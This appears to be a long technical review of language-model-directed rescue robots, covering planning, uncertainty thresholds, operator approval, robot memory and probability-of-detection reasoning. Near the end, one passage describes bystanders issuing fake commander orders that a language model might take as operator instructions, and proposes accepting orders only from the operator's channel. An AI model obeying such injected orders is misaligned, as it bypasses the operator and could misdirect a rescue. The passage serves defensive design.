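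In another design, the model writes a formal description of the problem and a solver does the planning. *PIP-LLM* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a planning language that defines each action by what must be true before it and what changes afterwards. For example, "enter the stairwell" might require that the robot is at the doorway and the route is open. The solver searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. Software checks the description and the plan, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt.

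At first the plan covers only what the team must do. Separate software then works out which subtasks can run at the same time and assigns robots to each. It requires

Q × x ≥ Y

where Y lists the skills a subtask needs, Q lists how much of each skill every robot has, and x marks the robots chosen. If a piece of debris needs two units of lifting strength and each robot has one, the software has to send two. Among the teams that can do the job, it prefers the one whose busiest robot travels least, and then the one with the shortest total distance. Shi and colleagues report more successful plans and less travel than earlier methods, mostly in simulated homes and warehouses.

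A solver can guarantee only that a plan fits the formal description, which may not match the order. If the model leaves out the fire, the solver may return a valid plan that goes through it. Shi and colleagues also assume that only the robots' actions change the environment, which is rarely true in a burning or collapsing building.

The third design uses learned policies, which are neural networks trained by trial and error, with rewards and penalties, to choose a robot's movements. The language model sets their goals and roles. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (Ravanbakhsh and Moradi, 2026) combines drones and ground robots in this way. The small stage-tracking network that Sebastián and colleagues trained is another example. Learned policies can react quickly to something no programmer foresaw, but they are hard to inspect. Training usually treats a hazard as a penalty that the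 reward for finding people can outweigh, not as a strict limit. Ravanbakhsh and Moradi report 20% to 30% higher rescue rates and 31% better hazard avoidance, but only in simulation. The 31% is a relative improvement, so a fire service can't tell from it how often the robots still went too close.

The designs can be combined. A learned policy could move the snake robot through rubble while a fixed tool stops it at the edge of the fire zone. Limits on any action that could hurt someone should be written in software that an engineer can read and test.

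### When the system should ask

A language model gives each possible next action a score, but an action with a high score can still be wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the score below which the system can safely ignore an action. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied it to robots that plan with language models. In its example, a robot is told to put a bowl in the microwave but sees more than one. A wrong guess could damage the microwave or start a fire, so the robot should ask which bowl.

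The method needs a calibration set, meaning a collection of past or rehearsed orders for which people have written down the correct actions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, set out the calculation for plans with several steps. For each calibration order, they find the lowest score that the model gave to any correct step. They then choose a threshold δ (delta) low enough that the desired share of orders, say 95%, pass it at every step. On a new order, the system keeps every action whose score is at least δ:

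possible actions = {a : score(a) ≥ δ}

If one action is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the operator to choose, and it stops if none of them is right. The guarantee is

P(the correct action is among those left at every step) ≥ 1 − α

where α (alpha) is the error rate the service accepts, here 5%.

Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.2. For "search the east side", the model scores the east wing at 0.55, the east car park at 0.30 and everything else below 0.1. The first two scores exceed the threshold, so the system asks, "East wing or east car park?" If those scores were 0.85 and 0.10, it would search the east wing without asking.

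A stricter guarantee means more questions. Wang and colleagues tested a small language model, which they had trained to leave fewer actions in doubt, on simple tasks in a simulated grid of squares:

| Target | Plans correct, with help | Steps that needed help | Missions with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 99.0% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

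At the 96% target, the system asked for help at about one step in eight, and more than six missions in ten needed a person at least once. Before training, the same model needed help at every step because it assigned such high confidence to wrong actions that the threshold had to let all six possible actions through. The missions consisted of tasks such as picking up a coloured ball, and the system always had a full list of the objects around it.

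The guarantee is an average over all orders, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out in its survey of such methods. If nine orders in ten are routine, a system could meet a 95% target by being right on 98% of routine orders and only 68% of unusual ones. In a disaster, the unusual orders may matter most.

The method also assumes that the new order comes from the same mix of situations as the calibration set. A rescue service that calibrated its system during dry daytime exercises has no guarantee at night in a smoke-filled building, with partly understood speech and a map that the collapse has made wrong. The model might give a high score to a wrong action and a low score to the right one. If only the wrong action passed the threshold, the robot would carry it out without asking, and nothing in the procedure would warn the operator.

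A threshold may still work after a modest change in conditions. Wang and colleagues kept their threshold and switched from keys, balls and boxes to traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars on a smaller grid. Their model still produced correct plans in 98.1% of 80 missions, asking for help at 6% of steps. But the types of task stayed the same and the objects were still easy to identify, so we can infer little from the result about a real disaster. A rescue service could calibrate with recordings and maps from its own exercises, including bad ones. It should still require approval for dangerous actions, however few options pass the threshold.

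### Missions that keep changing

Most tests of language-directed robots end when the robots finish a task. But a search for survivors can last days, and people may appear in an area that was empty an hour earlier. Mendoza and colleagues identified three ways in which a language model fails as the coordinator of such a mission. Its input keeps growing as orders and reports accumulate. Its planning gets worse as the number of robots and targets increases. And once the robots have covered the whole area, it does not send them to search it again.

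The researchers replaced the history with a summary of the current situation, which software rebuilds from the map each time it calls the model. The summary lists where the robots are, what they are doing, which tasks have failed, what the team has seen and how long ago, and which places have gone unvisited longest. The software calls the model again when a task fails, when the robots finish their tasks or when something relevant changes on the map. To reduce the planning load, the model can hand some drones to a conventional search program, which keeps them moving around the area and sends them more often to important places. The model decides only how many drones to hand over and handles the tasks that need more judgement.

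The test covered nearly 14 hours in a simulated city district of 100 blocks, each 250 metres across. Fire spread from two blocks while 14 groups of one to four people appeared and moved through the streets. Robots had to find them and escort them to a safe zone before a deadline passed or the fire reached them. The new system rescued 98% of the people and used 0.41 million tokens per run. The best alternative, based on the system from *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence*, rescued 89% and used 2.40 million.

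The other alternative rescued only 32.5%. It called the model when something relevant happened, but the model repeatedly treated exploration as finished because the robots had seen every block once. The model also tended to use the fast drones as escorts, which left no robot looking for the next group.

The researchers removed the remedies one at a time to measure what each contributed. Giving the model the full history instead of a summary lowered the rescue rate to 83.1% and almost tripled the number of tokens. Without the search program, the rate was 93.1% and the model used about twice as many tokens, although the people the robots rescued reached safety sooner on average. In one case, when the researchers hid the age of the observations, the model took the drones off the search after a single pass and the robots never found the last group.

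The gain is promising, but it comes only from simulation, with five runs of each system. An average run would include about 35 people, so a difference of nine percentage points is roughly three people. The researchers rebuilt the main features of the two alternatives in their own simulator rather than running the original software, and neither alternative was designed for open-ended missions. The new system can't yet take new orders from a person during a mission. It also used a large online model, which might be unreachable in a disaster.

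In the simulation, a drone that flies over people and misses them reports the place as clear, and the search program then sends drones there less often, which could delay finding the woman under the stairwell. The summary given to the model includes the age of each observation but not its quality, so a two-minute-old look through dust would seem more reliable than a clear view from an hour ago.

### What happened when operators used such a system

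Ji and colleagues tested LLM-CRF with ten drone operators, three of them experts and three novices. Each operator ran the same ten simulated missions with each of four methods, for a total of 400 trials. One drone mapped obstacles, a second searched for survivors with a thermal camera, and a third relayed the radio signal. A mission failed if any drone hit an obstacle, lost its link, flew too low over an unmapped area, or entered a zone of dangerous wind.

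In the full version, the operator saw a short summary of the plan and could open the model's reasoning and the code that would control the drones. The operator could approve the plan or say what was wrong with it. The researchers compared this version with the same system without the approval step, the language model alone, and operators who wrote the control code by hand. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, which gives a score from 0 to 100 based on questions about things like mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

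| | Code written by hand | Language model alone | LLM-CRF without approval | LLM-CRF with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Survivors found | 93.1% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 94.8% |
| Average time | 1,295 s | 393 s | 387 s | 463 s |
| Workload score | 71.2 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

Operator approval had the clearest benefit, cutting the failure rate from 38% to 6% while adding 76 seconds to the average mission. Without it, half of the failures happened because a drone flew into a wind zone that had appeared after takeoff, and most of the others came from a badly placed relay drone. Approval helped partly because operators could add information the model lacked, and not only because they caught its mistakes. For example, an operator who had received a weather alert could tell the system to avoid the northwest.

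The comparison with hand-written code is less useful. LLM-CRF was 64% faster, but nobody directs a rescue by writing and debugging Python. Most operators would draw an area on a map and let the drone's software plan the flight, which the study didn't test. The paper's abstract also gives the drop in workload as 42.9%, but the score fell by 42.9 points, from 71.2 to 28.3, or 60%.

Surprisingly, the operators reported less workload when they had to approve plans than when they didn't. They may have found it more stressful to watch a mission fail without being able to correct it. Practice may also have helped, because everyone saw the same ten missions several times. The model was small and dated from 2023, so a current model would probably do much better than 11% by itself. Six percent of the approved missions failed, which contradicts Ji and colleagues' claim that having the operator check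 the code removes the risk of errors by the language model during execution.

The study was a simulation, so how much a language interface would reduce an operator's workload during a real rescue is still unknown.

### How many errors approval can catch

Small errors add up along the chain. As an invented example, suppose that an order goes through five steps: transcription, inferring intent, grounding, splitting into subtasks and assigning robots. Each step is right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent of each other. Then

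0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.86

so about 86 orders in 100 come out right and 14 come out wrong. If the operator notices 80% of the wrong plans, about 3 orders in 100 still reach the robots with an error. If the operator notices only half, the number rises to 7.

In practice the errors won't be independent, because noise, smoke and an outdated map make several steps harder at once. They will cluster in the difficult orders, so the total number of wrong orders may be lower than 14, but more of them will come when the operator is busiest.

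An operator in a hurry is likely to catch fewer errors, because comparing the summary with the order is much quicker than checking the plan against something independent, such as the video, the map or a colleague's latest radio message. If "east side" appears in both the order and the summary, the plan looks right even if its coordinates are for the car park. If the speech recogniser missed the word "not", every later step will have processed the wrong order correctly, so the plan will be internally consistent.

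Missing items are also harder to notice than wrong ones. A preview that lists three robots and their routes may look complete even if it omits the fire. Because most plans are right, an operator who has approved twenty good ones will tend to approve the next one faster. Strong alerts can add to the problem. Merritt and colleagues warn that they may improve performance in the short term but narrow the operator's attention. A flashing request to approve the drone's route could keep the operator from noticing that the tracked robot has turned towards the fire.

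A vague confirmation question makes these problems worse. In one of ROSA's simulated demonstrations, a user told a robot to move forward as far as it could. The interface reported an obstacle about 4 metres ahead and asked, "Should I proceed?" The user said yes, and the interface then reported that the robot had moved forward 4 metres. Royce and colleagues mention no accident, but the user had agreed without being told how far the robot would move. The interface could have asked, "Move forward 3 metres and stop 1 metre before the obstacle?", which would have given the user a specific distance to check.

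None of these studies compared hurried with unhurried approval, so the fall from 80% to 50% in the example is only an illustration. The operators in the LLM-CRF study considered one simulated mission at a time. Their approval removed 84% of the failures, which is probably close to the best a rescue service could hope for.

Asking for fewer approvals would give operators more time for the ones that matter. A robot needs new approval before it enters the rubble or touches a beam, but a drone doesn't need it each time it takes another picture from a safe height. An order to stop should take effect at once. The preview should show the routes and the fire zone on a map, next to the operator's original words, and list any part of the area the robots can't search. The system should keep a copy of the preview, because investigators may need to know what the operator agreed to. Approval should apply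 only to the situation the operator saw. If the fire spreads before the tracked robot sets off, the software should hold the robot and show the operator the new plan.

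## Asking the robots what they have found

After an hour of searching, the three robots at the collapsed apartment building have recorded up to three hours of video between them. The operator asks, "Is anyone on the second floor?" Nobody at the command post has time to watch all the video, and language models still do poorly with videos that long. So software builds a searchable record while the robots work, and the model looks up a few entries to answer the question.

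### From camera to answer

Many systems follow the design of *ReMEmbR* (2024), a memory that NVIDIA developed for a single robot. Software cuts the robot's video into segments of about three seconds. A vision-language model writes a caption for each segment, such as "hallway with fallen ceiling panels, red jacket on the floor". Another model converts the caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A database stores the caption and its embedding with the robot's position and the time.

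When the operator asks a question, a language model turns it into one or more searches. The software computes

distance = ‖E(search words) − E(caption)‖

where E is the embedding, and returns the handful of captions with the smallest distance. The model can also search by place or time, for example for everything recorded on the second floor since 14:00. It reads the results, searches again if necessary and writes an answer.

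The model can't report a detail that the caption left out. *LVMem* (Khoruzhaya, Kalmykov and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores a link from each caption to the original image. When asked for the colour of a horse sculpture, two text-based systems guessed silvery because their descriptions mentioned only metal. LVMem opened the image and answered reddish brown. In *Industrial ReMEmbR* (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, 2026), warehouse robots store compressed video in a shared memory instead of captions, and a model describes a scene only when someone asks about it. To protect workers' privacy, the system can also blank people out before storing anything. A rescue service would have to make sure that this feature was off.

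These memories still make many mistakes. On a test with 210 questions about robot recordings from a university campus, LVMem answered about 77% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Yammine and colleagues tested an updated version of ReMEmbR on similar questions, and it retrieved only 24.6% of the video segments that contained the evidence.

"Is anyone on the second floor?" is especially hard to answer when nobody is there. The search always returns the closest captions, even when they match poorly, so it might return the red jacket. The memory may also have no record of a robot looking and seeing nobody. Khoruzhaya and colleagues deliberately leave out statements such as "no ATM is visible", because a search for an ATM would retrieve them instead of a caption describing one. This makes sense for finding things, but to answer "nobody",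 the software also needs a map of which parts of the floor the cameras covered, and how well.

### SUWAC and the robot dog

The research institute SRI stores rooms and objects instead of a long list of captions. Its SUWAC project (Shared Understanding for Wide-Area human-robot Collaboration) builds a 3D scene graph, a structured map that software can turn into text for a language model. *Graph2Nav* (2025) describes a version with four levels: small objects, large objects, rooms and the whole site. Objects have coordinates, rooms have boundaries, and doors connect the rooms. To answer the operator's question, software could list the rooms on the second floor and check each one for people. The graph is far smaller than a detailed 3D scan, so robots can exchange it over a poor radio link.

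SRI's *Robot teams that talk to humans* describes a demonstration in which a researcher asked a four-legged robot and a wheeled one to find a lost backpack and laptop. The four-legged robot offered to search a raised stage because the wheeled one would struggle with the steps, and together they found both items. In another demonstration, a robot looking for a hidden person went straight to the furniture large enough to hide someone. That works in a furnished room, and such a guess can help decide where to look first in a collapsed building. But it shouldn't rule out a space there, because a person may be alive in a gap that looks too small.

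SRI reports a 95% success rate for finding objects in unfamiliar places and attributes the figure to a paper related to the project. *SayCoNav* (Rajvanshi, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar rates of between 90% and 96% for SRI's robot teams in 50 simulated houses. The houses were intact, the targets were things like laptops and spoons, and the simulation gave the robots perfect route planning. A single robot with all the necessary equipment also reached 96%. Cooperation mainly saved time. Three robots with different equipment took 299 seconds on average when they coordinated and 537 when they didn't.

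The robots sometimes ignored an unexplored door or searched the same place twice. At a disaster site, ignoring a door could be worse than misidentifying an object. The rooms behind the door would be missing from the graph, so a model's answer that a robot had visited every room on the graph could be true even though those rooms had not been searched.

At Texas A&M University, Sandun Vitharana and Sanjaya Mallikarachchi led the development of a robot dog that takes voice commands and has a visual memory. A multimodal language model interprets the camera images and plans the route, while faster software avoids collisions. The robot stores where it has been and can reuse those paths, so it doesn't have to explore them again where there is no GPS or map. Texas A&M Engineering's *Meet the AI Robot Dog Built to Save Lives* gives no test results, so it's unclear how often the robot recalls a place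 or object correctly.

### False sightings and wrong rooms

A search failed to find a hiker who went missing in the mountains of southern Nara, Japan, in April 2023. Drone teams collected 98.9 gigabytes of images and video, and researchers used detection software to help inspect them. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (2023) shows that the software labelled tree limbs and rocks as people and missed members of the search team. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) reports that three methods together found only four images with possible signs of a person.

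A detector assigns each possible person a confidence score, and someone has to decide what score is high enough to report. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) uses one threshold for low-confidence targets and another for high-confidence targets, and requires the operator to approve each suspected target. Lower thresholds give the operator more false detections to reject, such as rocks, but they also catch more people, and the operator's review can't recover anyone the detector misses.

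Captions can also turn a correct sighting into a wrong answer. When researchers asked the ReMEmbR robot to take them to a soda machine, it went to a water fountain, because the fountain had been stored in its memory as a "silver machine". In *Spatial Memory by Agents, for Agents* (2026), simulated robots used a stored memory to look for objects in a house. In 20 of the 25 failed runs, the robot declared too early that it had found the target.

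A system may recognise a person correctly and still give the wrong location. LVMem's average position error was 35 metres with one language model and 50 with another, and the updated ReMEmbR had a median error of 67 metres. Much of this error comes from retrieving the wrong entry on a large campus. The error would be smaller in an apartment building, but a wrong entry could still mean the wrong room. Giving LVMem's model images made its answers about locations worse. Software should therefore determine the room from the stored coordinates and a floor plan, and the answer should include the uncertainty, such as "flat 2B or 2C".

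### Old observations

A robot's answer, such as "One person by the window", may have been true 40 minutes ago but no longer be true. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested what happens when stored information goes out of date. They gave a language model a map of 64 squares, with a note marking each as safe ice or a deadly hole. Then they changed about 14% of the squares and had the model cross the map. They gave it the current map at every step, but it still had the old notes.

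GPT-4o fell into a hole in 74.4% of runs with the old notes and 28.0% with no notes. When the model first checked the notes against the current map and removed those it judged outdated, the rate was 31.6%. Checking removed most of the harm, but the remaining notes gave no advantage over having none.

The navigation test used text and an older model. When Sun and Zhang showed six models the current map as a picture, the models' F1 scores for spotting outdated notes ranged from 0.067 to 0.887. A rescue robot has to make this comparison using camera images of a dusty building, which is much harder than using a clean coloured grid. A rescue service shouldn't assume that a model will detect that a staircase in its notes has collapsed.

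The wording of a question can make the problem worse. *STALE* (2026) describes a text assistant whose memory recorded that its user had lived in Seattle and then moved to Austin. When the user asked for Seattle neighbourhood resources, the search ranked the old entry first and the best entry about Austin tenth, so the assistant gave advice about Seattle. Similarly, "Is the man still by the window?" will tend to retrieve the entry that places him there, even if a later one places him on the stairs.

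One remedy is to retrieve every sighting and report the latest with its age. *STaR* (2026) does this for questions such as when a robot last saw a forklift, with answers like "8 mins ago". The software should also keep sightings that a robot can't confirm. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a robot stops heading for an object's remembered position after repeatedly failing to find the object again, but it keeps the memory because the object may still be there. If a robot sees a person at 14:05 but not at 14:30, the software should tell the operator both facts, because the person may have moved or smoke may be hiding them.

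### One robot's mistake, repeated by others

Robots can answer more questions if they share their memories. In *Memory in the Sky*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) collected images from several drones on a server, where a model captioned them. Answers from this shared memory were 88.5% correct in real-world tests, and a robot dog used it to find its way around places the drones had seen.

If the drone's caption describes a heap of clothes as a person, the error enters the shared memory, and the robot dog and the tracked robot will repeat it. An operator who asks all three robots might then mistake the repetition for confirmation. Every entry should therefore name the robot that made the observation, and the model should count observations instead of reports. Here it would answer, "One sighting, by the drone. No other robot has looked."

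Shared memory can also omit a correct observation. The radio link in Li and colleagues' system can't carry everything, so the server selects which drones should upload their memories. It generates questions from a sample of each drone's images and counts the wrong answers the existing memory produces. This is a sensible use of a limited link, but a drone with a clear image of a survivor may still be waiting to send it, so "no person in the shared memory" doesn't mean that no drone has photographed one.

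### What an empty search is worth

"Nobody found" is useful only if the search would probably have found someone. Search planners measure this with the probability of detection, d, the chance that a search of an area finds a person who is there. If p is the chance that someone was there before the search, then the chance after an empty search is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

For example, if 300 of 1,000 stairwells each contain a person, p is 0.3. With d = 0.7, the search finds 210 of these people and misses 90. The other 700 stairwells are empty, so 790 searches find nobody, and in 90 of those, or about 11%, someone is there. If a second independent search with the same d also found nobody, the chance that someone is there would fall to about 4%.

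| Probability of detection | Chance after one empty search | Chance after two independent empty searches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 26% |
| 30% | 23% | 17% |
| 70% | 11% | 4% |
| 90% | 4% | 0.4% |

The first row is closest to the case of the woman under the east stairwell. The tracked robot could see little through the dust from the doorway, so 10% is a reasonable guess for d. The look should have lowered the chance that someone was there only from 30% to 28%. Suppose the commander had put the west wing at 20%. A proper search of the stairwell, with d at 70%, would have made the west wing the better place to send the only free crew. After a look from the doorway, the stairwell was still the better choice. The commander can't tell from "East stairwell searched, nobody found" whether the robot searched the stairwell properly or only looked from the doorway.

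The second search has to be independent of the first. If the first missed the woman because of the dust, another look from the same doorway will miss her for the same reason, and the chance barely changes. Software that treats ten video frames from a stationary robot as ten independent searches, each with d at 60%, will wrongly put the chance of having missed a person at 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10,000.

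The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, shows how a wrong assumption about d can mislead a search. Early on, searchers listened for the aircraft's underwater beacons. Welsh's *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that this search apparently covered the crash site without finding the wreck. Working beacons would very probably have led searchers to it, so the area looked almost certainly empty. But the beacons might have been dead, and then listening again would not have helped.

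In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how, after two years of failed searches, they combined the results of those searches with the evidence about the crash. Their calculation allowed for beacon failure, so it did not rule out the area that had been searched for beacon signals. The next search, guided by their map of probabilities, found the wreck within a week. The method also works for urgent searches. According to the *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), the US Coast Guard uses a program of this kind every day to plan searches for people and boats lost at sea.

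A rescue service could estimate d for robots in buildings by hiding volunteers and mannequins during exercises and recording what share the robots find, separately for clear air, smoke and rubble. In a real search, the software would multiply that share by the fraction of the area the robot saw. If a robot sees 15% of a stairwell and would detect 60% of the people in view, d is 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%. The estimate of p is less certain, because it depends on judgements about who was home and where they might have gone. If people can move, the chance that someone is in a searched area rises again with time.

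### HEROIC

Chauhan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *HEROIC*, built some of this reasoning into a simulated team of one drone and one four-legged robot. The team receives an order such as "Find the person trapped in the warehouse". A detector looks for the target in the camera images, but it becomes unreliable when the target is less than about 30 pixels tall. The greatest useful distance is therefore

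distance = 244.3 × visible height / 30

where 244.3 is the focal length of the camera in pixels. For a standing person this gives 13.8 metres, and for someone with only 30% of their height visible, 4.2 metres. If the drone can't safely fly low enough to see the target, it stops searching and instead guides the ground robot to places where a person might be.

When a robot looks at a spot and sees nobody, it lowers the probability that someone is there, using a slightly different form of the search formula above. The robots set d to 60% at distances up to 15 metres, and it falls to 30% at 30 metres. Seeing nobody therefore reduces a 30% chance to about 15% from within 15 metres, but only to 23% from 30 metres away.

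The detector produces dozens of false sightings per mission, so the robots check each sighting before reporting that they have found someone. The robot must be close to the target and have detected it from at least two positions. A vision-language model then examines the robot's own image and can reject the sighting. The mission ends only when the second robot is there too.

The robots send each other plain sentences that begin with a tag, such as LEAD for a possible target, CONVERGE for a verified one, and HELP to ask for directions. Fast control software uses only the tags and coordinates, while a language model interprets the whole message. An operator can follow the exchange and redirect the team by sending a message.

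Two tags distinguish failures that a careless summary would combine. UNREACHED means that the robot couldn't get within 4 metres of a site, which stays open for another attempt. NOT FOUND means that the robot waited there for 30 seconds, turned to face the spot twice and detected nothing. The team then vetoes the site, and both robots avoid everything within 6 metres of it. With these tags, the report from the stairwell doorway would probably have been UNREACHED.

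The veto saves time on false sightings, but it shouldn't be permanent in a real collapse. In the collapsed-house simulations, at least 30% of the person was always visible. If someone were completely covered by rubble, the robot would also go 30 seconds without a detection, and then neither robot would come back. A rescue service could use the tag but let the veto expire, and allow the operator to lift it.

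Chauhan and colleagues used 158 simulated missions to compare HEROIC with five other ways of choosing where to search. A mission succeeded if both robots reached the target within 15 minutes and stayed there for 10 seconds.

| Scene | HEROIC | Best alternative in that scene |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed house | 90% | 40% |
| Collapsed warehouse | 82% | 21% |
| Farm | 89% | 74% |
| Open ground | 85% | 85% |
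| Hut in a forest | 83% | 88% |
| Hiker under dense trees | 72% | 76% |

HEROIC averaged 84% over the six scenes, and the alternatives averaged 35% to 54%. It was much better in the collapsed buildings, where the drone couldn't see the victims. Driving back and forth in straight lines worked slightly better than HEROIC under dense trees. The alternatives used the same detector and checks, so verification doesn't explain these differences.

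The researchers tested the value of the checks by removing them all in a simpler simulation with 300 missions per scene. Success fell from 86% to 12% on open ground, from 76% to 13% in the forest and from 82% to 8% in the collapsed house, because the robots kept declaring success at false sightings. The study didn't test the vision-language model's contribution separately, so requiring detections from two positions may account for most of the difference. The study also doesn't report how often NOT FOUND was wrong, which for a trapped person is the more important number. HEROIC has so far worked only in simulation.

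### What an honest report would include

Suppose the drone has looked through four of the nine second-floor windows and no robot has been inside. An honest answer to "Is anyone on the second floor?" would be: "Unknown. The drone saw nobody through four of nine windows at 14:20, 15 minutes ago. No robot has been inside." This takes about ten seconds to say and puts the conclusion first, followed by which robot looked, how much it could see and how old the information is. The screen can show the images and mark the unseen rooms on the floor plan.

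The report on the stairwell would be: "East stairwell not cleared. The tracked robot looked in from the doorway at 14:12. Dust hid everything past the first landing." A report of a possible sighting needs the same care: "Possible person in flat 2B or 2C, one thermal image from the drone at 14:20, not confirmed."

Ordinary software should supply the times, places and coverage, and the language model should only put them into words. The software could also block words such as "clear", "empty" and "searched" unless the probability of detection for that area is above a level the service has set. The chance that someone is in an area should appear on the map rather than in the spoken answer. "There is a 28% chance" sounds more exact than the estimates behind it, and the service would have to check such figures against the results of its exercises before using them. Over the radio, it is enough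 to say "The stairwell is still one of the most likely places."

### Whether operators decide better

People tend to follow automated advice even when they have reason to question it, which is called automation bias. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which soldiers looked for enemy targets with help from a system that was right 85% of the time. Some saw its suggestions on a handheld screen, and others saw them as an arrow in a head-mounted display. The arrow helped more than the handheld screen when the suggestion was right, but did more harm when it pointed to something that wasn't a target. A fluent spoken answer may be similarly persuasive, because it takes no effort to use and gives the operator nothing to inspect.

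According to the same paper, people's trust is more sensitive to false alarms than to missed targets. An operator discovers a false alarm when the "person" turns out to be a rock, but learns of a missed person only when someone else finds them. A system that rarely raises false alarms but often misses people could therefore keep the operator's trust for a long time.

Automation can also narrow what operators pay attention to, as Merritt and colleagues warned about strong alerts. *Communication between Teammates in Urban Search and Rescue* (Bartlett, 2015) cites a study in which operators with more automation watched the robot's video more closely but paid less attention to where the robot was, and felt lost when they had to steer it themselves. Similarly, an operator studying one possible sighting could fail to notice that another robot has stopped reporting.

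Bartlett's own experiment suggests that a good partner can have the opposite effect. Twenty pairs of people searched a virtual building with an inaccurate map. One person in each pair was the operator, who couldn't see the building, and the other played the robot. In some pairs the "robot" only followed instructions, and in others it acted independently. Operators with an independent partner marked the building's rooms more accurately, and their teams scored higher, although Bartlett had expected these operators to know less about the building. But the independent "robot" was a person, who could judge what the operator needed to hear.

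Some evidence suggests that stating uncertainty helps. Bartlett cites an experiment in which operators' trust matched a robot's abilities more closely when the robot gave feedback on its own performance. In another study by the same researchers, too much feedback lowered trust, yet operators still left the robot in control without correcting it. So a warning attached to every answer could make operators uneasy without improving their decisions. Measuring uncertainty can also help the software. In *Remember with Confidence*, Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026) scored how much the captions of one object disagreed when the robot saw it from different angles, and used the scores to find descriptions that needed a better view. This improved the system's answers on the campus questions.

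The evidence for linked images comes from tests on models rather than operators. In one LVMem test, five images raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 67% to 77%. Images would probably help an operator too, since a picture of the stairwell doorway shows the dust immediately. But the software has to choose the right picture, because a sharp image of the first landing would make the search look better than it was. The picture should also be the original. Yammine and colleagues can reconstruct scenes from compressed data, but the errors are mostly in fine textures and thin edges, and a hand among broken concrete might look like either.

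A timestamp helps only if the operator connects it with what has happened since. Reporting "seen before the aftershock" instead of "seen at 14:12" means the operator doesn't have to remember that the aftershock was at 14:20. Sun and Zhang showed that old information can mislead a model, but they didn't test whether people make better decisions when they know how old the information is.

None of these experiments tested whether uncertainty, images or timestamps help a rescue operator send a crew to the right place. These details are worth including because they give the operator a way to catch a mistake, but how much they help is unknown. A rescue service could measure this with a method from *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), in which viewers watched videos of drone missions that froze after a drone had explained its behaviour,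 then answered questions about the situation. Some operators would hear "East stairwell searched, nobody found", and others would get the longer report with its picture. The service could then compare where they sent the crew and how long they took to decide. The test should include areas that the robots had searched well, because a report that makes operators doubt every search would also waste crews' time.

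## Robots that question witnesses and casualties

People at a disaster site often know things that cameras can't show. A neighbour may have heard a woman calling from under the east stairwell, and the woman can say where she is hurt. A robot with a microphone and a loudspeaker can question both. The neighbour's answer affects where the robots search, and the woman's affects how soon a medic reaches her. The software has to decide how much weight to give answers it can't easily check.

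### Searching where a witness points

Researchers at Cranfield University in England have tried witness-guided search in simulation. A language model extracts details from a bystander's account that a search program can use, such as a place worth visiting or a hazard to avoid. The program learns by trial and error on two levels, one choosing the next goal and the other choosing the movements to reach it. Such learning is slow when the only reward comes from finding someone, because nearly every early attempt fails. The simulated robot trained more efficiently with the bystander's information, but how much sooner a robot would find someone in a real building depends largely on how often witnesses are right.

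The formula for empty searches can take a witness into account without trusting them completely. As an invented example, suppose a man is missing on a floor with ten flats, and each flat starts with a 10% chance of containing him. A neighbour says he is in flat 2B, and the rescue service assumes that such reports are right 70% of the time. Flat 2B rises to 70%, and the other nine share the remaining 30%, or about 3% each. A robot then searches 2B with a probability of detection of 70% and finds nobody. The chance that he is there falls to

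0.7 × (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 41%

A second independent search that finds no one lowers the probability for that flat to 17%, and a third lowers it to 6%. By then each of the other flats is at about 10%, so the robot should move on.

If the software treats the neighbour's word as certain, it starts with a 100% chance that someone is in the flat, and the formula still gives 100% after any number of empty searches. A single mistaken witness could therefore keep the robot in one flat for the rest of the mission.

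An honest report may also be out of date. If the neighbour saw the man an hour ago, and there is an even chance that he has moved since, the robot's initial estimate that he is in flat 2B should be nearer 35% than 70%. The robot should therefore ask when the neighbour saw him and whether they saw him themselves. If three neighbours repeat what the caretaker told them, the robot should count that as one report, just as it should count three robots repeating the drone's caption as one sighting.

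Lies are harder to handle because the software has no dependable way to recognise them from the words. Someone desperate to have a relative's flat searched first might claim to have heard voices there. To limit the damage, a witness's report should change the order in which robots search, but never remove an area from the search or relax a safety limit. If a bystander says the fire is out, the robot should keep its distance until a sensor or a responder confirms it.

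Bystanders may give the robot orders, such as "The commander wants you in the west wing." A language model can mistake a sentence like this for an instruction from its operator, since both reach it as text. The software should accept orders only from the operator's channel and pass on everything else as a witness statement. The operator's map should show the witness's exact words beside the place they refer to, because the model may interpret "the back room" as a different room from the one the witness meant.

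### What a medic asks, and why

Triage leaves no time for a medical history. A medic may start by telling everyone who can walk to move to a particular spot. Those who do can hear, understand and stand up, and most of them can wait for treatment. The medic then asks the others simple questions such as "What's your name?" and "Where are you?" The medic is less interested in the name than in how the person answers. Someone who replies sensibly is breathing well enough to speak and thinking clearly, whereas confusion may point to a head injury, blood loss or a lack of oxygen.

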